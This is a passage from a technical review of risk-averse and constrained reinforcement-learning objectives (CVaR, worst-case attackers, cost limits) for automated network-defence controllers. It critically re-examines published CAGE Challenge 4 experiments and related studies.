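Unavoidable losses can mask the losses that a controller could prevent. Suppose that in 5% of episodes the attacker destroys a server before any defender could act, for a loss of 500 points, and that all other episodes have smaller losses. Every controller then has the same 5% CVaR, 500 points, so training on CVaR does not reward preventing the smaller losses. Training on regret, the gap between a controller's result and the best achievable one, would avoid this problem, but only where the best achievable result is known.

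### Four objectives

In the formulas below, π is the controller's policy, L is its loss in an episode, R is its return, J is its expected return, and q is the attacker's strategy or the environment. Agent i's score is dᵢ, and Cⱼ is an operational cost with limit Bⱼ.

| Objective | Formula | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Minimise over π and t: t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α | Bad luck |
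| Worst attacker or environment | Maximise over π: the minimum over q of J(π, q) | An opponent, or wrong assumptions about the network |
| Worst agent | Maximise over π: the minimum over i of E[dᵢ] | Neglect of one agent |
| Cost limits | Maximise over π: E[R], subject to E[Cⱼ] ≤ Bⱼ for each j | Overuse of a disruptive action, on average |

These protections don't substitute for one another. A controller with an excellent CVaR against a scripted attacker can still have no defence against a different one. A team can do well against every attacker on the list while one of its agents does nothing, if the others compensate.

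### Training on CVaR

The CVaR formula is the one Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced, applied to a policy that can change. Its advantage for training is that, once t is fixed, the rest is an ordinary average, which standard methods can reduce. A simple version alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Set t to the loss that only a share α of the episodes exceed.
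3. Adjust the policy to reduce the average excess over t.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

Episodes that lose less than t have no excess and so contribute nothing to the third step. With a tail share of 5% and a batch of 200 episodes, the policy learns from about ten. Wang and colleagues prove that some such cost is inescapable. They consider a learner that repeatedly chooses among A actions for K episodes. In the hardest cases, its total shortfall from the best possible CVaR is at least proportional to

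√(AK/α)

The corresponding bound for the ordinary mean is √(AK). A learner in these cases may therefore need about 20 times as many episodes to reach the same average shortfall at a tail share of 5%.

The best action can also depend on what has already happened in the episode. If t is 50, a controller that has lost 45 points can lose only 5 more before further losses count, while one that has lost nothing can take more risk. Wang and colleagues handle this by adding the remaining allowance to what the controller observes and updating it after every step. A simulator can supply that number, but on a live network nobody knows the running loss, because some of it comes from undetected intrusions.

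Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, use a simpler policy that ignores the running total. It can fall short of the best CVaR, but it typically did well in their simulated tests, including diabetes and HIV treatment. To speed up learning, their method rates rarely tried actions higher than the evidence suggests, so that the program tries them more. They intend it for problems where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic, because the program has to encounter some of them to learn. That need is another reason to train network defenders in a simulator.

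### CVaR and errors in the simulator

A robust decision process is a model in which the probabilities of events are uncertain and the controller prepares for the worst ones within stated limits. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that minimising CVaR over a whole episode is equivalent to solving a problem of this kind. An imagined opponent may multiply the probability of each event at each step t by some factor δₜ, but along any sequence of events the factors must satisfy

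δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α

At a tail share of 5%, the limit is 20. The opponent could make one event 20 times as likely, or it could double the chance of each of four events in a row, which uses a factor of 16 and leaves only 1.25. The limit therefore prevents it from causing the worst outcome at every step.

CVaR training therefore also gives some protection against a simulator that understates the chance of trouble. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) considers both risks together. If the true probabilities can be up to K times the simulated ones, the worst-case CVaR at a tail share α equals the ordinary CVaR at α/K. For example, A's CVaR at 10% is 105, but if the simulator might give any outcome half its true probability, K is 2 and the relevant figure is A's CVaR at 5%, which is 200. A's CVaR at 10% would also be 200 if its disasters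 happened in 10% of episodes. K has to limit the error over the whole episode, because an error of that size at each of 500 steps would compound. Ni and Lai also define a version in which K depends on the situation and the action, which would suit a simulator that models scans accurately but models restores badly.

The equivalence has proved hard to use. Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm that tracks the tail share from step to step and was meant to find the best policy for every tail share at once. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that this algorithm can choose the wrong action. In a small counterexample, it calculated an action's CVaR as 100 when the true value was 0. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced such errors to a gap between the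 value the algorithm assigns to a policy and that policy's true CVaR. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy is best at every starting tail share. An organisation should therefore choose its tail share before training, not only before testing.

The same algorithm can be more cautious than necessary, as *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) explains. Suppose that an episode starts badly 10% of the time and the tail share is 10%. The imagined opponent uses its whole allowance to make the bad start certain, which gives the good start a probability of zero. If the episode then starts well, the algorithm plans for the strict worst case from that point on. A controller could therefore be most cautious in the 90% of episodes that start well. The paper proposes maximising the average return in those episodes while keeping the same CVaR.

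### Per-step and whole-episode CVaR

Some methods apply CVaR at every step instead of once to the episode's total. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a state s at step h as

V_h(s) = the maximum over actions a of { r(s, a) + CVaR_α of V_{h+1}(s′) }

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The calculation assumes that the next state will come from the worst share α of possibilities, and then assumes the same again at the following step.

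Whole-episode and per-step CVaR can give very different numbers. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of losing 100 points. The whole-episode CVaR at 10% is about 285 points. The per-step version gives 1,000, a loss that would occur in one episode in ten billion.

Du and colleagues recommend the per-step version for tasks where a catastrophic state is unacceptable at any moment, such as flying an unmanned helicopter near people, and consider the whole-episode version better suited to finance. Network defence involves both kinds of risk, because lost work accumulates over an episode but an attacker needs only one chance to destroy the backups. The per-step version is also harder to learn, because a dangerous state can determine the result even if the controller almost never visits it. Du and colleagues prove a bound on this difficulty that can grow as the rarest reachable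 state becomes rarer.

As the tail share approaches zero, the per-step version becomes a strict worst case over all possible random outcomes. This is a poor objective for an intrusion-response controller because, in the worst case, the sensors miss every attack, so a controller that responds well to alerts does no better than one that ignores them.

### Training against the worst attacker

Attackers choose their strategies deliberately, so an objective for adversarial conditions averages the controller's performance over random events for each attack strategy and uses the lowest average. Training usually proceeds in repeated rounds, in which one program learns to attack the current controller and the controller then trains against that attacker and earlier ones. Without the earlier attackers, the controller may lose its ability to stop them.

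Choosing between defenders at random may give a better worst-case result than always using the same one. In the MiniCAGE tests, the defender trained against the Meander attacker had a worst mean score of −79.0, and the one trained against both attackers had −79.2. If the published means are accurate, an organisation that picked between the two at random before each episode, using the defender trained against both attackers 32% of the time, would expect a mean score of about −66.7 against either attacker. This works only if the attacker has to commit to a strategy without knowing which defender it faces.

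Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, make this dependence on the attacker's knowledge precise. In their model, an attacker secretly controls a fixed subset of a team of agents and can replace those agents' actions with others. (Computer scientists call such faults Byzantine.) The team's best guaranteed return satisfies

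V_h(s) = the maximum over planned actions a of the minimum over replacements u of E[R + V_{h+1}(s′)]

The team loses nothing by following a fixed policy if the attacker sees the plan before replacing part of it, but may need to randomise if the attacker has to act without seeing the plan.

Their most important result concerns what a team can learn from experience. The team sees its own plans, the rewards and the resulting states, but not which agents are compromised or what they did. Sun and Wang define security regret as the total gap, over K episodes, between the best guaranteed return and the return that each policy used would have guaranteed. They split it exactly into two parts:

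security regret = return regret + response gap

Return regret compares the best guaranteed return with the expected return against the attacker actually present. The response gap is how much more each policy would have lost to the worst possible attacker.

Suppose a service can run on either of two servers. A compromised agent could crash it on one of them but never does so during training. Every episode earns the full reward of 1 on either server, so the return regret is zero and the records look the same whichever server is vulnerable. The learner therefore cannot tell which server is vulnerable, however long it trains against this attacker. In at least one of the two possible cases, it will choose the vulnerable server at least half the time on average. The guaranteed return is 1 on the safe server and 0 on the vulnerable one, so after 100 episodes the expected security regret in that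 case is at least 50. Sun and Wang prove the general result that, for any learning method, there is a case in which the security regret after K episodes is at least K/2 while the return regret is zero.

The gap disappears if the attacker in training always makes the worst response to the current policy. In that case, Sun and Wang give a method whose average security regret shrinks towards zero over more episodes, but it depends on a planning step that they do not show how to compute efficiently. The impossibility result also assumes that the team learns only from its own experience. A researcher with a simulator can go beyond that experience by trying attacks that no attacker has yet used, but the standard attacker script in CAGE Challenge 4 does not search for the defenders' weaknesses.

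### CVaR and strict worst case in one study

A designer can treat luck and the opponent differently within one objective. Anand and Teixeira (2023), in *Risk-based Security Measure Allocation Against Actuator attacks*, do this for an industrial control problem. An attacker sends false commands to actuators, the devices that act on a physical process, and the defender can protect only some of them, for example by encrypting their commands. The attacker knows the system perfectly and does as much damage as it can without triggering the detector. The defender is unsure of some of the system's physical properties, which the study represents by a random quantity x. If S is the set of protected actuators, the two objectives are

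minimise over S: CVaR over x of { the maximum over attacks of damage(S, x) }

minimise over S: the maximum over x of { the maximum over attacks of damage(S, x) }

Both assume the worst attack. They differ only in how they treat the defender's uncertainty about the system.

In one example, the defender could protect three of six actuators, and chose 1, 2 and 3 under the CVaR objective but 1, 2 and 6 under the strict worst-case objective. Over 500 sampled versions of the system, the CVaR choice had the lower median damage. This is expected of a less extreme objective, particularly because CVaR here was the mean of the worst half of cases, which is a mild tail measure.

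More surprisingly, the CVaR choice also had the lower maximum damage, which the strict objective is meant to minimise. This is probably because both calculations minimised an upper bound on the true damage, which is easier to compute, and then rounded the answer to a yes-or-no decision for each actuator. An exhaustive search using the true damage gave a third answer, actuators 2, 3 and 6, although its CVaR was only 0.02 better than that of the first choice. The study illustrates that a strict worst-case objective can be sensitive to approximation, but one small example cannot show that CVaR is generally better. It also concerns a single decision made in advance, not a controller that responds during an attack.

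### Training for the worst agent

Once each agent has its own score, training can rely on the fact that the lowest score equals the lowest weighted average:

the minimum over i of dᵢ = the minimum over weights λ of Σ λᵢdᵢ

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The training program starts with equal weights, improves the team's weighted score for a while, moves some weight to the agent that is doing worst, and repeats. An agent that neglects its zone soon accounts for most of the reward, so it is no longer lost in the noise from its teammates.

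The drawback of scoring a team by its worst agent is that the other agents count for little. A team whose five agents each detect 60% of attacks beats a team in which four agents detect every attack and the fifth detects half, even though the second team's mean detection rate is 90%. The first team is a poor choice if the fifth agent's zone contains only a few printers. And if no agent could detect more than half of the attacks in that zone, the objective does not reward the other four for detecting more than half in theirs. Weighting each zone by its value and measuring each agent against the best achievable score in its zone would reduce both problems.

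### Training under cost limits

Cost limits let a designer say how much disruption is acceptable without deciding how many points each Restore should cost. The usual method is to let training find that price. Each limit gets a Lagrange multiplier λⱼ, a penalty per unit of cost, and the problem becomes

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: E[R] − Σ λⱼ(E[Cⱼ] − Bⱼ)

After each batch of episodes, the program improves the policy at the current prices and then updates them:

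λⱼ ← max(0, λⱼ + η × (average Cⱼ − Bⱼ))

where η is a small step size. Suppose the limit is 50 Restores per episode, the controller averages 60, and η is 0.01. The price of a Restore rises by 0.1 points after each batch until the controller uses fewer. If the average falls below 50, the price falls too. Because each price reacts to the previous batch, training can swing between too many Restores and too few, and the final controller may come from either side. Its costs therefore need a separate test.

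A limit on the average still permits bad episodes, as Silva's tests showed. The designer can instead limit the share of episodes that go over budget, by setting C to 1 in those episodes and 0 in the rest. The controller then gains nothing by cutting 80 Restores to 60, since both exceed the budget. A limit on the CVaR of the cost rewards that improvement, but it brings back the difficulty of learning from a few episodes.

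A limit also has to be achievable. If no policy can meet it, the penalty's weight keeps rising during training until the original reward hardly matters. In CAGE Challenge 4, for example, the attacker always holds at least one machine in the contractor's network, so a limit of zero compromised machines would produce a controller trained to reduce compromises at the expense of everything else.

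## Tests of risk-averse and constrained training in network defence

Silva tested CVaR training and cost limits on the five-agent team in CAGE Challenge 4. The cost limits reduced the share of episodes with too many Restores from 100% to 0.3%, but the controller that achieved this scored slightly worse than a team that did nothing.

### The safety contract

Silva calls the team's budgets of 50 Restores, 10 Restores without a visible alert and 20 traffic changes per episode a safety contract.

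All the learned defenders in the table below use versions of PPO. MAPPO, the multi-agent version, trains the five agents using a neural network that takes all their observations as input and estimates the expected return. MAPPO-MLP processes the observations with an ordinary neural network, while MAPPO-GAT first arranges them as a graph of hosts and zones. Both learn from reward alone. CVaR-MAPPO learns only from the worst episodes in each batch. C-MAPPO-GAT adds the cost limits to MAPPO-GAT. ACD³-GAT combines the limits with a CVaR term, a running estimate of the attacker's behaviour and a step that can replace a proposed action.

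| Defender | Episodes (runs) | Mean return | CVaR at 10% | Restores per episode | Episodes with over 50 Restores | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 140 (3) | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 140 (3) | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426.1 | 100% | 10.7% |
| MAPPO-MLP | 200 (1) | −3,937 | −6,226 | 316.2 | 100% | 1.5% |
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355.4 | 100% | 3.5% |
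| CVaR-MAPPO | 100 (1) | −5,131 | −6,509 | 429.6 | 100% | 9.0% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% | 0% |
| ACD³-GAT | 600 (3) | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48.2 | 13.8% | 0.3% |

CVaR is given for returns, so higher is better. A catastrophic episode is again one with a mean alert level above 8.

### How the screening works

Both constrained methods have a hard limit as well as a penalty during training. Once the team has used up a budget, the program blocks any further action that counts towards it.

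ACD³-GAT also predicts how each kind of action would change the risk to the network:

1. Each host starts with a risk of 0.5 for a process alert plus 0.5 for a connection alert.
2. The program applies the action. A Restore multiplies the host's risk by 0.05, for example, and blocking traffic cuts the spread factor α from 0.3 to 0.03.
3. Risk spreads twice along the graph. The new risk at node v is max(p_v, 1 − Π(1 − αp_u)), where the product runs over its neighbours u.
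4. The program averages the risks, giving servers twice the weight of user machines, and adds a penalty for the action's operational costs. It prefers the allowed action with the lowest total.

A host with both alerts has a risk of 1 and passes a risk of 0.3 to a clean neighbour in one round. After a Restore, its risk is 0.05 and it passes on 0.015. Silva set these numbers by hand and says they need recalibrating for any other network.

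It is unclear how much this prediction contributes. In a 30-episode check, ACD³-GAT had identical results whether it used the prediction or a different safeguard, which refers uncertain decisions to a person.

### Worse than doing nothing

Doing nothing matches or beats C-MAPPO-GAT on return, CVaR, Restore violations and catastrophic episodes. If returns are roughly normal, the 200-point difference in mean return has a standard error of about 120 points, so it could be due to chance. ACD³-GAT's mean return is 1,352 points below that of doing nothing, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Two longer training runs gave almost the same mean, −8,132.

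Any defender can choose to do nothing, so a competent one should not do much worse than that. The limit on traffic changes may partly explain a much worse result. Blocking and reopening both count towards the limit, so a team that has made 20 changes can't reopen a connection it has blocked. The team then loses points whenever users need that connection for the rest of the episode.

A simple rule-based defender in the same study supports this explanation. It restores a machine after a process alert and blocks traffic after repeated connection alerts, but its published description includes no rule for reopening traffic. It scored −8,124, almost the same as ACD³-GAT. The random defender scored about 3,000 points better despite averaging 426 Restores per episode to the rule-based defender's 116, which counts against Silva's view that excessive Restores caused the poor score. Measuring the points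 lost through blocked connections would settle the question.

### How much came from training

The hard limit would have prevented most violations by itself, so the fall from 100% to 0.3% does not show that constrained training worked. As described, the limit allows a team to exceed 50 Restores only when several agents issue one in the same step. A team with one Restore left could issue five at once and finish on 54. With this rule, even the random defender would exceed the limit by at most four.

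ACD³-GAT seems to have relied heavily on the hard limit. If no episode had more than 54 Restores, the episodes within the limit must have averaged at least 47 for the overall mean to be 48.2. The team therefore used most or all of its allowance in a typical episode. At the random defender's rate, the team would use 50 Restores in about 59 steps and could not restore anything in the remaining 441.

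The hard limit also weakens the training penalty. The penalty per Restore starts at zero and rises after each batch by 0.01 times the average excess over 50. Because the hard limit keeps that excess to at most four Restores, the penalty can rise by only 0.04 points per batch, and it falls whenever the average is below 50. It therefore gave ACD³-GAT little training signal about which Restores were worth making.

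C-MAPPO-GAT's average of 15.5 Restores is far below the limit, so something else must have kept it low, perhaps learning or one of the other limits. Silva's list of remaining experiments includes a version with only the hard limit and one with only the training penalty, which would separate the two effects.

### Whether the limits reward inaction

All three limits count actions, so a team that does nothing always satisfies them. Silva also says that an acceptable team must contain the intrusion, but the formal definition of the contract omits this condition. The catastrophic-episode rate does not measure containment either, since it was zero for a team that let the attacker act freely.

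Silva argues that losing some return is necessary because an organisation could not deploy a defender that breaks its operating limits in every episode. This is a good argument against MAPPO-GAT, which issued about seven times the permitted number of Restores, but it gives little support to C-MAPPO-GAT, because having no defender at all gets a similar or better score. A useful contract would also set a minimum level of protection, such as a required improvement over doing nothing in both mean return and CVaR.

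The limit of 50 Restores does not by itself force a team to be passive. Rice and colleagues found that H-MARL Expert averaged 37 Restores per episode with a mean return of −136, while KEEP averaged 77 with a mean of −187. Doing nothing scored −6,593 in their tests and −6,792 in Silva's, so the two sets of scores are on a similar scale. H-MARL Expert's average is within the Restore limit, but some episodes may exceed it, and its traffic changes might exceed their limit of 20.

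The Restore counts in the table probably overstate downtime. Silva's defenders use the documented observation, so they may send commands to busy agents. When Rice and colleagues switched off KEEP's own check for busy agents, the simulator dropped 57% of its Restores. These dropped Restores would also count towards any limit on the team's commands.

By contrast, the limit on Restores without an alert is too lenient, because a Restore counts as justified if the agent can see an alert on any host, not just the one it restores. Rice and colleagues used a stricter test and found that 72% of KEEP's Restores were on hosts named in an alert. Only 46% were on hosts the attacker controlled.

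### The CVaR result

CVaR-MAPPO had a worse CVaR than MAPPO-MLP (−6,509 against −6,226) and six times the rate of catastrophic episodes. Silva concludes that CVaR reweighting alone is not enough at this length of training. But each method had only one run, and CVaR-MAPPO trained for half as many episodes.

CVaR-MAPPO in fact seems to have learned almost nothing. Its mean return was within 18 points of the random defender's, and its Restore count and catastrophic-episode rate were also similar. The way it selects episodes may explain this. From a batch of M episodes, it keeps the worst

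k = max(1, ⌊0.1M⌋)

and gives all the others a weight of zero. Silva uses batches of eight for ACD³-GAT, which makes k equal to 1. The intended worst tenth is then the worst eighth, represented by a single episode. If CVaR-MAPPO used the same batch size, its 100 episodes made 12 full batches, so it learned from only 12 episodes. The result is therefore evidence that this version learns slowly, not that aiming for a better tail makes the tail worse.

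ACD³-GAT is not a good test of CVaR training either. PPO adjusts the policy according to each action's advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. Leaving out the other terms, the published formula for the combined advantage is

A′ = A − 0.1wA

where w is 1 in the worst episode of the batch and 0 in the other seven. The worst episode therefore gets a weight of 0.9 and the others a weight of 1. This is the opposite of the stated aim, which is to emphasise the worst episodes. The minus sign may be a misprint that is absent from the program, but with a plus sign the weight would be only 1.1.

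Another term is meant to penalise weakness against a learned attacker. As printed, it subtracts the same number from every advantage in a batch, but the next step subtracts the batch's average advantage, which cancels it out. So this term could not have changed the policy.

### Scores from training episodes

The scores in the table appear to come from training episodes. Silva calls them evaluated episodes, but for every learned method their number equals the number of runs times the training episodes per run. MAPPO-GAT, for example, had three training runs of 200 episodes each and 600 evaluated episodes. In a separate evaluation on familiar network layouts, it averaged −3,548, 431 points better than its score in the table.

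If so, the CVaR figures partly measure how badly each controller performed before it had learned, whereas an organisation needs the CVaR of the finished controller. Suppose a controller scores −6,000 in its first 20 training episodes and −3,000 in the next 180. Its CVaR at 10% over all 200 episodes is −6,000, although the finished controller never scores below −3,000.

Silva's main training runs were also very short, at 200 episodes or fewer. Extending three of the methods to 300 episodes, with two new runs each, changed no mean by more than 54 points and left their order the same. However, when Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch, it kept improving for much longer. In separate tests, it averaged about −2,211 after 500 episodes and −458 after 2,000, with four training runs at each point. Three of those runs continued to 10,000 episodes, and all three improved further.

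The comparison is therefore between controllers that had barely learned to defend the network, so it can't show how CVaR or cost limits would affect a competent one. A better test would start from a trained controller such as KEEP and use batches of about 200 episodes, so that the worst tenth of each batch contains 20. It would score the finished controllers on new episodes.

### New layouts and an adaptive attacker

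Silva also tested some of the finished controllers on network layouts that they had not met in training, against the usual scripted attacker.

| Defender | Mean return | Restores per episode | Episodes with over 50 Restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT | −3,517 | 345.7 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −7,286 | 14.9 | 0% |

C-MAPPO-GAT stayed within the Restore limit in all 120 episodes, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 2.5%. This is good evidence that its compliance carries over to new layouts. It protected the network no better than before, with a 10% CVaR of −9,433. The test left out ACD³-GAT because how it chooses targets depends on the layout.

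The other stress test used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed copy of each defender for 20 updates. The table shows the change in each defender's return since the attacker's first update.

| Defender | Worst change | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT | −1,147 | −835 |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | −476 | −8 |
| ACD³-GAT | −541 | +680 |

The constrained defenders lost fewer points, which Silva associates with their safety mechanisms, but a defender that already scores no better than doing nothing has less to lose. If MAPPO-GAT started near its average in the main table, it would still be about 1,900 points ahead of C-MAPPO-GAT's average there after losing 1,147 points. ACD³-GAT gained 680 points against an attacker that was training to beat it, so either the attacker learned little or the scores varied by hundreds of points by chance. With only one trained copy of each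 defender, the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Trident* (2026) tests a stronger attacker that uses language models to search for attack sequences, and reports an average performance loss of 628% across four leading CAGE Challenge 4 defenders. Good defenders start from scores close to zero, so the same point loss is a larger percentage for them, which makes the figure hard to compare with MAPPO-GAT's loss of roughly 30%. For a defender that normally scores −190, a 628% loss is about 1,200 points, similar to MAPPO-GAT's worst drop.

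### Training against harder attackers

Rice and colleagues ran a small test of whether training against a harmful attacker helps. They modified the standard script so that it gains full control of machines faster, returns more often to machines it already controls and spends more of its time there doing damage. This attacker, called Wrecker, lowered KEEP's mean return from −187 to −1,116. They then continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs, and did the same with a milder version. The table shows the change in mean return against the attacker used in training, averaged over three evaluations.

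| Attacker in training and testing | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecker | +72 | +109 | +26 |
| Milder version | −52 | +70 | −124 |

Even the largest gain recovered only about an eighth of the 928 points that KEEP lost to Wrecker. In two of the three runs against the milder version, the extra training made KEEP perform worse against that same attacker. The differences between runs persisted when the researchers repeated the evaluation with new random choices, so they came mainly from the training. Someone who trained only once could have concluded that the extra training helped or that it did harm, depending on the run.

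A more systematic approach is the double-oracle method, which *CyGym* (2025) adapts to network defence. It builds up a collection of attackers and defenders:

1. Start with a few strategies for each side.
2. Calculate the best random mixture for each side, given the strategies collected so far.
3. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture.
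4. Add both to the collection and repeat.

This would guard against the narrowness of training on Wrecker alone, because each round looks for an attacker that exploits the current defence. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) states that if every new strategy is the best possible response, the process reaches an equilibrium of the full game, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate responses, so this guarantee does not strictly apply. It also concerns expected return, not the tail.

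### Limits that change without retraining

Limits on actions had more encouraging results in a different kind of network. Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, studied networks of connected devices in which a central server tells the switches how to handle traffic. A learned agent at each switch can drop or quarantine suspicious traffic, but each such action adds to the server's work. In their model, the server's backlog d changes at each step according to

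d ← max(0, d + new requests − capacity)

Suppose the server can handle 100 requests per step and normally receives 95. If the agents' defensive actions add 10 more, the backlog grows by 5 per step and reaches 500 after 100 steps. New blocking rules then take effect late, and the defence can overload the network it protects.

Jamshidi and colleagues use language models to review past episodes and propose changes to the agents' shared rules, such as forbidding demanding actions when the backlog is high. The system adopts a change only if it passes stress tests without making other results worse. Within five rounds of changes, the share of episodes with a catastrophic overload fell from 11.6% to 2.3%. They also report that degradation at the worst-affected agent fell by 36.8%.

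The fall in overloads required no retraining of the agents, so these gains are evidence for well-chosen limits, not for a risk-averse training objective. Silva's method resembles ReGuard's runtime rules in this respect, but ReGuard's limits respond to the current state of the network, whereas Silva's block an action for the rest of the episode once the team has used up its allowance. Detection did not get worse, since macro F1 was 9.1% higher than with PPO agents trained without constraints.
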